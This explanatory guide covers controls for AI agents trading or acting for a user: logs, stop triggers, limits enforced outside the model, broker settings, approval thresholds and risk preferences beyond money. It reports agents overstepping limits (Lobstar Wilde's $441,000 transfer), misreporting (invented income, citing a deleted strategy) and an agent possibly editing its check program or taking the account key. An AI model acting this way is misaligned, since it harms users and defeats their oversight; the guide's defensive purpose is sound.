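|---|---|
| Say whether an action is risky, given a short description | over 98% |
| Spot the risk in a full record of an agent's actions | 60–88% |
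| Avoid the risk when acting as the agent | 5–26% |

The models would probably do better in ordinary use than they did in the last row, because Tang and colleagues built the test from cases in which agents had already done something risky. The models date from mid-2023 to early 2025. They did far better, with pass rates of 45% to 80%, when a second copy of the model checked each action before it happened. A safety instruction alone usually helped less.

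Trading agents can also state a risk without acting on it. Barton and colleagues had agents calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position. The agents stated this distance in 45% of their opening trades but chose the same sizes anyway. Maria's agent may explain her $60,000 line perfectly and still buy too many shares, so she needs a record of what it does.

### What to log and when to stop the agent

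The log should let Maria reconstruct each decision without relying on the agent's memory. Some of Barton and colleagues' agents invented income that their trading platform never paid, so fills, fees and balances should come from the broker. For each decision she should keep:

- the time, the model's version and the exact instruction in force;
- the account's cash, holdings and debts before and after;
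- the prices and other information the agent used, with their publication times;
- the order the agent proposed, any change that software made to it, and the order the broker filled;
- the agent's stated reason and goal;
- failed attempts, retries and missed checks.

With this record, she can tell whether a loss came from the market or from the agent. If she holds $40,000 in the fund and it falls 10%, her account should lose about $4,000, which is no reason to stop the agent. If the account loses $7,000, something else has happened. An unexplained gain deserves the same attention, because an agent that makes $8,000 when the fund rises 10% may be holding twice the shares she allowed.

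These signs should stop it:

| Warning sign | Maria's trigger |
|---|---|
| It breaks a hard limit | One breach, even if the agent corrects it |
| It tries to win back losses | Any purchase after a fall, except at the quarterly rebalancing |
| It trades more than its task requires | More than one unplanned purchase in a quarter |
| It changes its goal or assumptions | A new target, γ or forecast that she did not approve |
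| Its results don't match its holdings | An unexplained gain or loss of more than $500 in a month |
| It relies on an old instruction or an invented fact | One case that affects an order |
| Its process fails | Two missed daily checks in a row, or repeated invalid answers |

The dollar amount and the counts are judgment calls that another user might make differently. The sign about old instructions comes from a real case, in which one of Barton and colleagues' agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later.

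When a sign appears, Maria should cancel any open orders, block new purchases and save the log before she changes anything. If she no longer trusts the agent to sell, she has to check her position limit herself every trading day until she finds the fault and the agent passes her saved tests again.

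## Enforcing limits and approvals outside the model

Maria's log helps her find a mistake after an order has gone through. To prevent the mistake, she needs limits enforced outside the language model, by ordinary software, the broker or the account, so that they hold whatever the model decides.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

According to ForkLog, the developer Nik Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000 on 20 February 2026 and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers created a memecoin with the agent's name, and the agent received about 5% of the supply. Two days later, a user on X asked it for money to treat a sick uncle. SolanaFloor reports that the agent tried to send tokens worth about $300 but sent all 53 million it held, worth about $441,000 at the market price. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes but got only about $40,000,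 probably because there were too few buyers.

Accounts of the cause differ. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the error to a misread request. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) blames a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance, so that it mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that it sent 1,000 times as many tokens as intended and values them at about $250,000. The same controls would have worked in every version:

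| Control | What it does | Would it have stopped the transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate funded account | Limits the loss to what the account holds | No, the agent emptied its own wallet of the tokens |
| Capped permissions | Rule out whole kinds of action, such as sending money to other people | Yes, along with the intended gift |
| Software check before each order | Refuses any order that breaks a fixed rule | Yes, with a cap of $500 per transfer |
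| Cumulative cap | Limits the total over a day, week or month | Yes, and also a long series of small gifts |
| Approval | Holds the order until the user agrees | Yes, if Pash had read the amount |
| Notification | Tells the user what has happened | No |
| Stop switch | Prevents further orders | No, the transfer was already final |

A separate account normally limits the loss to what the user puts in. Pash put in $50,000, but after the gift of tokens, the agent could lose several times that on paper. Maria's account could also outgrow her original limit if her investments do well. She could move gains to an account the agent can't reach, but then the agent wouldn't invest them.

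Permissions can be very narrow. The agent wallet described in Coinbase's developer documentation lets an agent pay for certain online services, but only the user can send money to other addresses or change the spending limits. This restriction would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer even if no one had noticed it.

Notifications and stop switches help only with what happens next. B2BROKER's *Full-access safety* warns that nobody can undo a filled order. If Maria's agent bought $40,000 of the wrong fund and the fund fell 3% before she saw the notification, she could sell it, but she would already have lost $1,200.

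### A software check before each order

A short program between the agent and the broker could enforce Maria's position limit in four steps:

1. Read the cash, holdings and unfilled orders from the broker.
2. Calculate the most she may hold in shares today.
3. Add up the shares she owns, any purchases waiting to go through and the new order.
4. Send the order if the total is within the limit. Otherwise refuse it and record why.

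Suppose the account is worth $76,000, with $30,000 of it in shares. The account exceeds her $60,000 line by $16,000, and the limit on shares is twice that, or $32,000. The program therefore refuses a $5,000 purchase and allows a $2,000 one. If the agent sends two $2,000 orders at the same moment, the program has to refuse the second, which it can do only if it counts unfilled orders toward the limit.

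The program should refuse purchases when it can't get these figures from the broker, but always allow sales that bring Maria back within her limit.

The program counts as enforcement outside the model only if the agent can't get around it. An agent running on Maria's computer might be able to edit the program, or find the access key to her account and send orders directly. Only the program should hold that key, and it should run somewhere the agent can't change it.

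Maria can enforce part of her limit without any software. If she funds the agent's account with $40,000 and keeps the other $40,000 in cash elsewhere, the agent can't start with more than $40,000 in shares. But this doesn't make the agent sell after prices fall, and a badly faulty agent could still lose everything in its account, leaving her with $40,000, well below her $60,000 line.

### What six platforms let users set

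Most customers will rely on whatever their platform enforces. Robinhood, Coinbase, Public and eToro have all opened to agents in 2026, as have the Austrian broker Bitpanda and the German bank Scalable Capital. Their controls, as described in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, Public's *Agents*, Bitpanda's *MCP Server*, Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing* and similar pages, differ a lot:

| Platform | Where the agent can trade | Limits the platform enforces | Approval |
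|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account | The money in that account | On by default for built-in agents; outside agents can trade without it if the customer tells them to |
| Coinbase | The portfolios the user selects | A maximum per order and per 24 hours, if the user sets them | Depends on the AI app |
| Public | The customer's accounts, as set out in a plan | The amounts in the plan | Once, for the whole plan |
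| eToro | A separate sub-portfolio | The money invested in it | No approval step in the setup guide |
| Bitpanda | The customer's account | Daily maximums for buying and selling, if the user sets them | For each order or in advance |
| Scalable Capital | The customer's account | One of three permission levels | Before each order |

Coinbase enforces its caps on its own servers, so neither the agent nor a prompt can change them. A cap of $0 stops all new orders but still lets the agent cancel existing ones. Orders have no cap until the user sets one, and the caps don't cover closing a position or converting currencies. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so a market order can cost more than the cap. For purchases, the user can avoid this by having the agent specify the amount to spend.

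Whether Coinbase users are asked to approve an AI agent's order depends on the model. In Coinbase's tests, Claude previewed each order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order immediately. A user who switches from one app to the other could lose the approval step without changing any setting.

An agent can set Bitpanda's limits at the user's request, but they are permanent for each access key, so loosening them requires a new key. The separate limit on sales could hurt someone like Maria, whose agent has to sell $8,000 of shares after a 20% fall in the fund. With a daily selling limit of $2,000, that would take four days. Bitpanda says on one help page that trades go through only when the user confirms them, but adds in an announcement (Bitpanda, 2026) that users can consent to later orders in advance.

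Public uses AI to write a plan, then carries it out with ordinary rules. Once the customer approves the plan, it runs the same way every time. This removes most of the risk that the agent will improvise, but the plan covers only what the customer thought of. Customers can also run several agents at once. One of Public's examples limits an agent to $2,000 each quarter, so three agents with that limit could spend a total of $6,000 each quarter.

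On eToro, the agent trades a virtual balance, and its positions are copied proportionally with the customer's money. In eToro's example, a customer invests $2,000 and the virtual balance is $10,000, so each position is copied at a fifth of its size. Anyone who gives such an agent dollar limits has to scale them to match.

Robinhood's protections depend on which agent the customer uses. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that approvals are on by default for built-in agents, but Finder reports that the company is still introducing them for outside agents. An outside agent can trade in only one of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can read the balances and order history of all of them. Robinhood plans to let agents trade continuously, which will be hard to do if the customer must approve every trade. For Robinhood's agent credit card, the customer sets a spending limit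 and can require approval of every purchase.

PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* describes Scalable Capital's launch on 25 August as the first by a European bank. The customer approves orders before they go through, and Scalable Capital allows deposits and withdrawals only on its website and app. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes how the AI drafts an order and the customer submits it on the broker's platform, so an agent can't approve its own request in the chat.

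None of the six describes a limit like Maria's, which changes with the value of her account. To enforce it, she would need her own software or a platform where she approves each purchase.

### Payment mandates

An agent that shops also has to show the seller and the bank that it had permission to buy. It can do this with a payment mandate, a signed record of what it may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025 with backing from more than 60 companies, is one standard for these records.

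Suppose a user wants a dog toy for no more than $30. If the user is present for the purchase, the first version of AP2 works like this:

1. The agent records the request in an intent mandate.
2. The agent and the shop put together a cart with the exact toy and price.
3. The user approves the cart, and the user's device signs a cart mandate.
4. The bank and card network receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

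If the user will be away, they sign the intent mandate in advance, and it states the price limit and any other conditions. The agent can then buy the toy when it finds one that meets these terms.

A digital signature is a number calculated from a document and a secret key. Anyone can check whether the signature matches the document. Changing even one character breaks the match, so a signed mandate would fail the check if an agent changed $30 to $300.

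A mandate proves what the user agreed to, but the signature is valid even if the agent misunderstood the request and the user signed without reading. A price limit also doesn't stop the agent from buying the toy ten times, unless the mandate limits the number of purchases or total spending. Mandates work only where someone in the payment chain checks them. AP2 covers purchases from merchants, so Maria's share orders still depend on her broker's controls.

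### Safeguards in 26 options-trading systems

Wang and Saxena examined how common such controls are in AI systems that trade options. They scored 26 systems, including all eight broker interfaces they found and the seven most popular open-source projects.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can act with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Require a person to approve every order, whatever the settings | 3 of 26 |
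| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit before each order outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a maximum | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |

Ten of the 17 systems that can act alone had no approval step. The other seven had one, but either the agent could complete it without a person or the user could turn it off. At one broker, the agent that requests a confirmation code can also submit it, so the step may catch a careless mistake but doesn't require a person's approval.

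A cap on order size doesn't prevent an unbounded loss. Under a $500 cap, an agent could still sell a call option for $200 without owning the shares, and the possible loss would have no limit. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unbounded loss had a cap on order size.

Requiring the customer to approve every order may not prevent an unbounded loss. Two brokers required this, and an unbounded loss was still possible at both. An order missing its protective part, such as a put spread without its second put, looks like a routine trade that brings in money.

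Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that brokers calculate the largest possible loss on each order and refuse the order if that loss is unlimited or above the account's maximum. They also recommend that each confirmation go through a channel the agent doesn't control and apply only to one exact order, so that the agent can't get approval for one trade and place another.

Wang and Saxena checked each system for 18 safeguards. The two systems that enforced the most had eight each, but were less popular than some that enforced fewer, with zero and three stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. No broker interface enforced more than three. Wang and Saxena rated Public's interface for outside agents as having no approval step and no limit outside the model, unlike the planned agents in Public's own app.

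These scores come from public documents, so Wang and Saxena may have missed safeguards that a company never described. They also chose nine of the systems to illustrate different designs, so the totals don't give rates for the whole market. And options are unusually dangerous, since an agent that only buys shares without borrowing can't incur an unbounded loss.

### When the agent should ask

An approval threshold is the size or kind of action above which the agent must ask its user first. Asking is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

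chance of error × share of the trade lost × size of the trade > cost of asking

Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of asking ÷ (chance of error × share of the trade lost)

Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, a wrong order loses 5% of the amount traded, and each approval request takes $2 worth of Maria's attention. The threshold is $2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.05), or $2,000. On a $500 order, the expected loss from error is 50 cents, so the agent should go ahead. On a $40,000 order, it is $40, so the agent should ask.

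The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The assumptions above | $2,000 |
| 0.5% of orders are wrong | $8,000 |
| 5% of orders are wrong | $800 |
| Maria notices only half of the wrong orders | $4,000 |
| A wrong order loses everything, as with a transfer to a stranger | $100 |

Maria's tests can help her estimate the error rate, though 59 runs without an error would show only that it is probably below 5%. Until she has more evidence, she might set the approval threshold at $800. For a transfer that nobody can reverse, the threshold is so low that Lobstar Wilde should have asked for approval even for a $300 gift.

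The formula treats every dollar of loss the same, which is reasonable for trades that are small compared with Maria's savings. It also ignores the harm that waiting for approval can cause. If her position limit requires a sale while she is asleep, waiting for her approval would leave the account over its limit until she wakes up, so those sales should go ahead without it.

### Why many small orders defeat the threshold

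If the threshold applies only to single orders, the agent could invest $38,000 in 20 purchases of $1,900 without asking for approval. It might have a good reason, since traders often split large orders to avoid moving the price. The expected loss from error is $38, the same as for one $38,000 order.

The errors are also likely to occur together. If the agent has misread Maria's instruction, all 20 orders may be wrong for the same reason, and she would lose 5% of $38,000, or $1,900. Asking her one question before the second order could have prevented almost all of that loss.

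The software should therefore add up all purchases since Maria's last approval and require her approval again before the total passes $2,000. The first order would go through, and the second would wait for her approval. She could then approve the remaining $36,100 as one plan.

A daily cap alone is too weak, because an agent allowed $2,000 a day could invest $40,000 in 20 trading days without asking. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, requires agent wallets with a global limit to have caps per transaction, day, week and month. A monthly cap of $5,000 would match Maria's limit of $60,000 in purchases a year, though she would have to approve the first $40,000 purchase separately.

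Bitpanda's budgets reset each day, so an agent could use one day's budget just before the reset and the next day's just after. Coinbase prevents this by applying its cap to a rolling 24-hour period.

Only Maria should be able to raise a cap. Circle emails a code to confirm any change, which protects her only if her agent can't read that inbox.

### Whether people read what they approve

Most recent evidence on approvals comes from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. Many users may be approving requests without reading them.

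A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 98% of an agent's orders are right, someone who checks every order perfectly will approve 98% of them. To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers would have to mix wrong orders in with the right ones and count how many each person catches.

People require an agent to get approval less often as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let a coding agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

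That habit suits programming better than trading. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while a trader who steps in late has already bought at the market price. Anthropic also sells the coding agent, so it benefits when users are comfortable with fewer interruptions.

Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of the warnings doctors see when they prescribe drugs, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Overriding was often correct because many warnings were irrelevant to the patient, but frequent false alarms also make it easier to dismiss an important one.

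The same could happen to Maria. With a 2% error rate, she would review an average of 49 good orders for every bad one. If she starts noticing only half of the bad ones, each request prevents half as much loss, and the right threshold doubles. A very low threshold can therefore defeat its purpose, because the extra requests make her less attentive to the ones that matter.

### Fewer requests in better places

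Hard boundaries can replace many permission requests. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version of Anthropic's coding agent that could work freely within a restricted set of files and websites. In the company's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%. Maria's list of permitted assets and her position limit could also reduce her agent's requests, since it wouldn't need her approval for a small purchase of the share fund within her limit.

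Another AI model could screen the rest. Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The checking model in Tang and colleagues' test also let some risky actions through. This kind of reviewer is a useful extra check, but it can't replace a fixed limit, because a model is still making the decision.

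Maria could use these rules:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Purchase of the share fund, with less than $2,000 bought since her last approval | Goes ahead |
| Purchase that takes the total above $2,000 | The agent asks |
| First purchase of any company's shares | The agent asks |
| Any options trade | The agent asks, showing the largest possible loss |
| Sale that her position limit requires | Goes ahead, and she gets a notification |
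| Transfer to anyone else | The account doesn't allow it |
| Change to a limit | Only Maria can make it, in the broker's own settings |

If she doesn't answer, the agent should buy nothing, and the request should expire at the end of the day because prices may have changed. With one large purchase at the start and perhaps one request at each quarterly rebalancing, she would get about five requests in the first year.

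Each approval request should show Maria how the order would affect her savings, not just how many shares it would buy. For example, it could read, "Buy $3,000 of the share fund. You would then hold $39,000 in shares, and your limit today is $40,000. If shares halved, your account would fall to $60,500." The broker or Maria's own software should calculate these figures, because a mistaken agent could get them wrong in the request as well as in the order.

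Maria can also test how carefully she reads approval requests. A friend could prepare ten samples, two of them with a wrong fund or an extra zero. If she approves either of those two, she should rely less on her own review and lower the caps.

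## Specifying risk for decisions that are not about money

Dollar caps and approval thresholds work for Maria's savings. But suppose she also lets agents drive her car, handle her job applications and, if she is unconscious, advise on her treatment. A γ only makes sense for an amount that can double or halve, and half a job has no clear meaning. Savings can recover from a bad year, but some mistakes are permanent, as when a patient dies after doctors stop treatment. And if the car speeds, it may hurt someone other than the person who chose the setting.

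### Driving styles

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human supervises. The manual page Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Stays under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | Matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
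| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The names put the profiles in order, but a driver can't tell from them how much likelier a crash becomes at each step.

An older version of Tesla's manual also described a setting for how far above the speed limit the car could go, as a percentage. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that Tesla removed this setting in version 14 of the software, and that one journalist's car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Standard mode. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in August that Tesla had no plans to bring back a user-set maximum. Owners also complained that the profiles changed between software updates. Some found Standard too fast, while others saw Mad Max drive below the limit.

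These profiles mix a preference with a limit. A driver might want frequent lane changes but no speeding, and none of the five descriptions combines the two. Maria's investment instruction separates preference from limit, with a γ for the first and a cap on shares for the second. A driving instruction could likewise combine any style with a fixed maximum speed.

US regulators have so far put the responsibility on drivers. When some drivers reported that Mad Max could exceed speed limits, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for more information and said that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation of Full Self Driving, prompted by 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and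 23 injuries. The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Those reports concern the whole system, so they don't show how dangerous Mad Max is.

European regulators have restricted the setting. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a cut in the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts. Germany had said it would support EU-wide approval only with the 10% cap. The Swedish Transport Administration wanted no margin, and warned in a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2026) that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

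A driver's own attitude to risk can't settle this, because pedestrians bear much of the added danger of driving faster and save no time. On a 30 km/h street, the old margin allowed 45 km/h. Over one kilometre, that saves the driver 40 seconds, but the car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy if it hits something. At 33 km/h, the driver saves 11 seconds and the energy rises by 21%. Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* reports that a Belgian pedestrian-safety group found the system speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.

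A robotaxi may have no driver to hold responsible. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The petition cites three videos and no injuries, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Choosing for a patient who cannot speak

When patients can't decide for themselves, relatives or other surrogates usually decide for them. Under the standard of substituted judgment, surrogates should choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that often no treatment is clearly best. The choice then depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

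*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a choice between two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all. The second treatment loses fewer years on average (1.8), but a reasonable patient could choose either. A surrogate who knew exactly how much the patient valued each year would still need to know the patient's attitude to risk.

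Surrogates often have little evidence of what a patient would want. Most people never write down their wishes, and the documents that exist often don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that surrogates predict patients' choices incorrectly in about a third of cases.

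In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to help predict which treatments a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various medical scenarios. The model would then compare a patient with the people surveyed and estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler expected it to be at least as accurate as surrogates.

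Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed predicting a patient's preferences with a language model fine-tuned on material the patient had left behind, such as messages and posts. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if this material reveals what the patient wanted, people can read it directly and see its context, and that if it doesn't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what other people want.

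The objection is strongest when a surrogate has time to read and the evidence is clear. A model might still help by finding three relevant messages among 20,000. It should then show the messages to the surrogate, who can judge whether they bear on the decision.

Surrogates seem open to using such tools if they still make the decisions themselves. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. The surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups.

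Accuracy alone is a poor test of a predictor. If 70 of 100 patients would want a treatment, always predicting "yes" is right for 70 of them, which is more accurate than a surrogate who is wrong a third of the time. But it is wrong for all 30 who would refuse.

The two kinds of error may also differ in seriousness. Suppose that wrongly withholding a treatment is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, and that q is the probability that the patient would refuse it. Withholding it is better only if:

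q × 1 > (1 − q) × 4, which means q > 80%

So a 65% probability that the patient would refuse isn't enough to justify withholding the treatment. The factor of four is a value judgment that isn't in any survey of treatment preferences. Maria could state her own factor while she is well, or a surrogate could supply it, but an agent that answers only "yes" or "no" makes that judgment for them.

### A job offer and the standard gamble

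Everyday tasks also involve weighing a missed chance against a bad outcome. Suppose Maria's job-search agent receives an offer from a start-up that expires tonight, and accepting it means resigning from her current job. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a choice like this, with a score for how good each outcome is for the person:

| Outcome | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
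| The start-up fails, and she has to take an unpleasant job | 20% | 1 |
| Moderate success, with long and boring hours | 50% | 4 |
| Great success | 29% | 6 |
| Extraordinary success | 1% | 7 |
| She keeps her current job | certain | 4 |

The offer has an average score of 4.01, so a risk-neutral person would narrowly favor accepting it. If the agent counted the 1% chance of extraordinary success as great success, the two options would tie at 4.

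Maria can produce scores like these without putting a price on anything. She first ranks the outcomes from worst to best. The ranking alone lets her reject any option that is worse than another in every case, but it can't settle this choice, because the start-up could turn out better or worse than her current job.

The standard gamble fills that gap. It scores the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. The agent asks Maria to choose between her current job for certain and a gamble between those two outcomes, and varies the chance of the worst one until she finds the options equally good. If that chance is q, her current job scores 1 − q. For someone who finds the current job as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of failure and a 50% chance of extraordinary success, the job scores 0.5, which matches its place halfway between 1 and 7 in the table.

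The answer also reflects caution. These three people would all agree with the scores in the table, but they weigh chances differently through Buchak's function h:

| Attitude | Highest chance of failure they would accept | Value of the start-up offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, h(p) = p² | 29% | 3.10 | stay |
| Neutral, h(p) = p | 50% | 4.01 | accept |
| Bold, h(p) = √p | 75% | 4.88 | accept |

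If Maria answers 29%, the agent can't tell whether she dislikes risk or likes her job more than the table implies. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that the standard gamble measures value properly only for risk-neutral people. The ambiguity does no harm in this decision, because an agent that used her answers about each outcome without adjustment would also tell her to stay. But it shouldn't reuse those scores for a choice without risk, such as how much extra commuting a better job is worth.

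The odds deserve as much attention as the scores. If the chance of failure were 10%, with the chance of moderate success adjusted to match, the average score would be 4.31. If it were 30%, the average would be 3.71. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that some people dislike not knowing the odds, which is different from giving extra weight to the worst outcome. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may want the agent to find out more about the start-up's finances, while someone who dreads the worst outcome may want a way back if the start-up fails.

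### Forbidden outcomes, reversible steps and questions

Maria can also name outcomes she would not accept at any odds. But a ban on an outcome can be impossible to obey. "Never leave me unemployed" would rule out the start-up, yet her current employer could also dismiss her, and a car told never to risk an injury would have to stay parked. She should therefore ban actions, or set a maximum probability for the outcome. For her job search, she might write:

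- "Never resign for me, and never accept an offer."
- "Don't put anything in an application that I haven't confirmed."
- "Don't contact my current employer."
- "Reject any job that would leave me without health insurance for more than a month."

Under the first rule, the agent can only ask Maria about the start-up, so she loses the offer if she doesn't answer tonight. The rule is still worth following because a resignation is hard to take back.

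Maria's attitude to risk can matter much less when she can reverse her decision. Suppose her employer will let her take a year's unpaid leave to try the start-up. If it fails, she returns to a job that scores 4 instead of taking one that scores 1. The offer is then worth 4.18 to the cautious person, 4.61 to the neutral one and 5.20 to the bold one. All three would now accept. The cautious person would still accept even if an awkward return lowered the old job's score by up to half a point.

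An agent should therefore look for a reversible version of a risky step before it tries to work out more precisely how cautious to be. It could book a refundable ticket, save an email as a draft, or ask for a short trial before signing a long contract. Doctors can often start a treatment and stop it later, though a patient who never wanted it suffers in the meantime. Some steps are only partly reversible. If Maria withdraws a job application, the employer still knows she applied.

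The same calculation can help the agent decide when to ask Maria. It can evaluate the options with a cautious, a neutral and a bold attitude to risk. If the same option is best under all three, more information about her attitude won't change the choice. If the best option differs, as it does for the original offer, the agent should ask her, unless the stakes are too small to justify interrupting her. A standing rule that reserves a decision for her, like the one about resigning, still applies even when all three attitudes lead to the same choice.

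### Why a financial profile does not carry over

A company could go wrong by using Maria's investment γ of about 3.1 for all her decisions, as the two treatments show. Suppose a patient has 20 years left to live. The risky treatment then gives a 90% chance of 20 years and a 10% chance of 2 years, an average of 18.2. If the agent put years into the utility formula with a γ of 3.1, it would rate that treatment as equal to 5.8 years for certain. It would give up more than 12 years of life on average to avoid the gamble, and nothing Maria said about her savings suggests that she would want that.

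A general label such as "cautious" carries over better than γ does, but not very well. Dohmen and colleagues found a single component that explained about 60% of the variation in answers to their six questions. If every pair of answers were equally correlated, that would imply a correlation of about 0.52 between any two. So if someone's answer about money is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for their answer about health is only half a standard deviation above average. Knowing the first answer narrows the likely range of the second by only about 15%.

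Some of the variation in people's answers across areas is noise, so their real attitudes may vary less than their answers do. However, answering every question in one survey can make the answers look more alike. Models fine-tuned on financial choices also changed much less in other areas than in finance.

The agent can treat a financial profile as a weak first guess, then ask the 0-to-10 question again about health, driving or work. For an important decision, it should ask about that specific decision. Someone may take large risks with their career because they have savings to fall back on, and be careful with those savings because they may need them if the career goes badly.

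### When nobody knows the person's attitude

Sometimes the agent can't ask about a person's preferences. Buchak proposes a rule for this case, using the example of an acquaintance with a painful shoulder. The cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. A person could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose preferences you don't know.

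Buchak's general principle is to assume that a person has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless you know otherwise. Whether an agent must always follow an attitude it knows is a separate dispute. Buchak also leaves open whether you need to know the person's attitude in general or in the relevant area. An agent may know only a person's financial profile, and since risk attitudes are only weakly linked across areas, it has a reason not to count that profile as knowledge of the person's attitude to health risks.

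The rule can allow a choice that risks the worst outcome. Suppose relief scores 10, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. A risk-neutral helper would use heat if the chance of a spasm were above 50%. If h(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude, a helper following Buchak's rule would use heat only if the chance were above about 65%. Buchak gives no formula for where reasonable caution ends, but her example of too much caution is someone who never leaves home by car for fear of an accident.

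She supports the rule by considering what the helper could say afterwards. If heat causes intense pain, "it might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse, but if ice does nothing for a spasm, "heat might have caused intense pain" is a good one. She thinks a bad result needs a stronger justification than a missed improvement, although both need some. If you don't know whether someone prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, neither flavour is a safe default, and you might reasonably go with what most people like. But a majority willing to take a risk would not justify imposing it on someone who might belong to the minority.

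But caution also harms people. Suppose an agent chooses between the two treatments for 1,000 patients whose attitudes are unknown. With h(p) = p², it gives everyone the treatment with a certain loss of 2 years. With the other treatment, 900 of them would have lost nothing and 100 would have lost 18 years each. The cautious choice saves those 100 a total of 1,600 years but takes 1,800 years from the other 900. Buchak can reply that the 100 have a stronger complaint because each would lose so much more. That is a respectable moral view, but the 900 are harmed too, and nobody will ever be able to identify them.

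Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to choose the riskier option for someone else. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* explains that Hecht has in mind cases where a gamble offers a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. If a score of 5 marks that level in Maria's job choice, her current job would certainly keep her below it, while the start-up would give her a 30% chance of rising above it. Other philosophers conclude the opposite, that an agent acting for a vulnerable person has especially strong reasons to be cautious.

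People don't follow a consistent rule when they take risks for others. A meta-analysis cited in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* found that they are more cautious than they would be for themselves in some settings and less cautious in others. Buchak also extends her rule from one stranger to whole societies by giving more weight to the people who are worse off. *Rank weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that, when the results of a policy are uncertain, this can favour choices that everyone affected would rationally reject. The rule is therefore a doubtful guide for a fleet of cars, whose settings affect many people at once.

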